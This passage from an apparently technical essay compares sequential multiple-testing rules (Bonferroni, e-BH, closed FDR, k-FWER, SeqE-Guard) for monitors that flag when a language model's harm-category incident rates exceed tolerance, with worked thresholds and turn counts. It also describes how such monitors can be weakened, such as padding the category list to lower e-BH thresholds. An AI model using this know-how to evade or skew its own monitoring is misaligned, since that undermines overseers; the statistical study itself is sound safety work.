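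In another design, the monitor issues warnings at a much lower threshold, such as 4, then tests only the flagged categories, using only new turns and a Bonferroni correction for the number flagged. If it flags one category, the warning takes about 72,000 turns and the confirmation 155,000, for a total of 227,000 instead of 310,000. The confirmation stage controls the FWER regardless of how the monitor chose the categories, provided that the new turns are independent of the old ones.

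This works only if there are few false warnings. A category at its tolerated rate has roughly a 20% chance of ever reaching the warning threshold of 4, so 19 such categories could add about four false warnings. The confirmation threshold would then be 100, and the total wait would return to 310,000 turns. If the quiet categories instead average 2 incidents per 100,000 turns, each has at most about a 1.3% chance of a false warning, and most of the saving remains. A monitor that repeats the procedure must also divide the 5% limit among the rounds.

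### Limiting the share of false alarms

The main alternative to the FWER is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false. With $V$ false alarms among $R$ alarms in total,

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

If every category is within tolerance, every alarm is false, so the FDR and the FWER are equal. They differ once some alarms are correct. Suppose ten categories exceed tolerance and a monitor always flags all ten, but also raises one false alarm half the time. Its FWER is 50%, while its FDR is $0.5 \times 1/11 \approx 4.5\%$.

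Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a procedure called e-BH that controls the FDR. It sorts the $K$ e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{k\alpha}.$$

The procedure then raises alarms for the $k$ categories with the largest e-values. With five alarms out of 20 categories, each needs an e-value of at least 80 instead of 400.

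The proof is short. If e-BH raises $R$ alarms, each flagged category has an e-value of at least $K/(R\alpha)$, so $1/R \le \alpha e_i/K$. Adding this up over the false alarms gives

$$\frac{V}{R} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \in T} e_i ,$$

where $T$ is the set of categories within tolerance. Each e-value in the sum has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most $\alpha$, whatever the dependence between categories. The usual method for p-values needs independence or a particular kind of positive dependence. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) adds that the monitor may choose any set of $S$ categories whose e-values all exceed $K/(S\alpha)$, a freedom that p-values do not offer.

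The table compares the methods when several rates double at once. It gives the threshold for each bad category and, in brackets, the approximate number of turns needed to reach it. The figures assume that evidence grows at the same average pace in every bad category and is close to zero in the others.

| Categories that double | Bonferroni | e-Holm | e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 (310,000) | 400 (310,000) | 400 (310,000) |
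| 5 | 400 (310,000) | 320 (299,000) | 80 (227,000) |
| 10 | 400 (310,000) | 220 (279,000) | 40 (191,000) |
| 15 | 400 (310,000) | 120 (248,000) | 27 (170,000) |
| 20 | 400 (310,000) | 20 (155,000) | 20 (155,000) |

e-BH is therefore no faster when only one category goes wrong, but much faster when five or ten do.

For a harm monitor, though, the lower thresholds let whoever draws up the list make false alarms about self-harm more likely by adding categories that are almost certain to exceed their tolerated rates. If a monitor set every tolerated rate at 5 and raised alarms for the 17 OpenAI categories in which GPT-5.4 exceeded that rate, an 18th alarm would need an e-value of only about 22. A category exactly at its tolerated rate has about a 3.6% chance of ever reaching 22, compared with 0.2% for 400.

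An e-BH alarm for one category can also disappear because another category's e-value falls. Suppose five categories have e-values of 85, which sets off alarms for all five, and the other 15 are close to zero. If one of the five drops to 60, the remaining four each need 100, so all five alarms disappear. The monitor cannot use each category's peak e-value instead, because Tavyrikov and colleagues found that e-BH can then exceed its limit.

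As with e-Holm, the evidence must be valid on the combined record of all categories. Wang and colleagues warn that if it is valid only on each category's own record, the FDR could be as high as $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$ times the limit. For 20 categories and a 5% limit, that is about 18%.

For detectors of problems that start late, the choice of criterion also affects how soon to expect a false alarm. If error over patience is limited to 0.05 per 52 weeks, the Bonferroni rule of Dandapanthula and Ramdas guarantees an expected wait of at least 1,040 weeks until the first false alarm. The FDR rule guarantees at least 208 weeks if up to four categories really get worse.

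### A better version of e-BH

In practice, e-BH often has an FDR far below its limit, as *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes, which means that it misses problems it could have caught. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, improve it with a generalised form of closed testing. Their method gives every set $S$ of categories an e-value $e_S$, such as the average of its members' e-values. It allows a list of alarms $A$ if, for every $S$,

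$$e_S \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{|A \cap S|}{|A|} .$$

The fraction is the share of alarms that would be false if $S$ were exactly the set of categories within tolerance.

Suppose hate and harassment are the only two categories, with e-values of 35 and 15. e-BH raises no alarm, because it requires either one e-value of at least 40 or two of at least 20. The closed version raises both alarms. It requires an e-value of only 10 for each category alone, since each is half the list of alarms, and an average of 20 for the pair, whose average is 25. Even e-Holm, which controls the FWER, raises the alarm about hate, because both 35 and the average of 25 are above 20.

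Xu and colleagues also show that users can choose the error criterion after seeing the data. In this example, the monitor could use the same e-values to report either hate alone under the FWER or both categories under the FDR. A developer might withdraw the model only in response to alarms on the FWER list and use the FDR list to decide what to investigate.

### Tolerating a few false alarms

Another option is to limit the k-FWER, the chance of $k$ or more false alarms. With $k = 2$, a Bonferroni-style rule for 20 categories needs an e-value of 200 instead of 400. The expected number of false alarms is then at most 20/200 = 0.1, so the chance of two or more is at most 5%. At the harmful rate, detection takes about 36,000 fewer turns.

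*Multiple Hypothesis Tests Controlling Generalized Error Rates for Sequential Data* (Bartroff, 2014) gives procedures that limit the k-FWER, the chance of k or more false alarms, as data arrive and under any dependence between streams. They can also limit the chance of clearing several harmful categories by mistake. A related version limits the chance that the share of alarms that are false exceeds a chosen value, such as 10%. Controlling the FDR limits only the average of that share.

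The k-FWER is a poor choice when a single alarm can cause a withdrawal, because a procedure that always raised one arbitrary alarm and no others would meet the limit for $k = 2$.

### Counting problems without naming them

A monitor may know how many categories are above tolerance before it knows which ones. Fischer and Ramdas designed SeqE-Guard, their method based on products of e-values, for this purpose. It gives a lower bound on the number of categories in a set that are above tolerance (the false null hypotheses). With at least 95% probability, the bounds are correct for every set and at every time, so the monitor can choose which set to report after seeing the results.

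The method multiplies the e-values as they arrive to get a lower bound on the number of problems among all the hypotheses so far. Whenever the product reaches 20, the method raises the bound by one and removes the largest e-value from the product. Fischer and Ramdas illustrate this with five e-values.

| Hypothesis | E-value | Product | Lower bound | E-value removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
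| 2 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1 | – |
| 5 | 14 | 22.4 | 2 | 14 |

At least two of the five null hypotheses are false, although no single e-value reaches 20. Bonferroni would require an e-value of 100 to reject any one of them, and e-BH also rejects none.

This follows from closed testing. To show that at least two of the five hypotheses are false, the method must rule out every case in which four or five are true. Its local test multiplies the e-values in a set in order of arrival and rejects the set if the running product ever reaches 20. Four of the six sets to be tested contain the first two hypotheses, so their products reach 20 at the second step. The other two sets each leave out one of the first two hypotheses. The final product is 22.4 without the first and 28 without the second, so the test rejects all six sets.

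SeqE-Guard requires the e-value of each true null hypothesis to have an expected value of at most 1, given all the earlier e-values. Tests of successive releases on fresh turns can satisfy this condition, but tests of different harm categories on the same turns may not. If hate and harassment tend to occur in the same turns, the product of their e-values can grow even while both are within tolerance, and the 95% guarantee may fail.

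Quiet categories cause a different problem, because a single e-value near zero can pull the product close to zero. Fischer and Ramdas therefore recommend hedging, which replaces each e-value $E$ with $1 - \lambda + \lambda E$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each quiet category can at most halve the product. In their simulations of 1,000 hypotheses, hedging raised the bounds substantially.

Fischer and Ramdas offer ArbE-Guard for e-values with unknown dependence. It uses weighted averages instead of products. One reason they give for needing it is data collected from the same subpopulation, and harm categories that share graded turns are a similar case. But a weighted average can't exceed the largest e-value, which is 14 in the five-hypothesis example, so ArbE-Guard finds nothing there.

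ArbE-Guard is more useful once several categories have strong evidence. Suppose 20 categories have equal weights, five have the same large e-value and the other 15 have e-values close to zero. ArbE-Guard reports at least one problem category when the five e-values reach 80, and at least two when they reach 100. At the harmful rate, reaching those thresholds takes about 227,000 and 238,000 turns. Bonferroni would take about 310,000 turns to identify any of the five. e-BH would identify all five when their e-values reach 80, but under its weaker guarantee.
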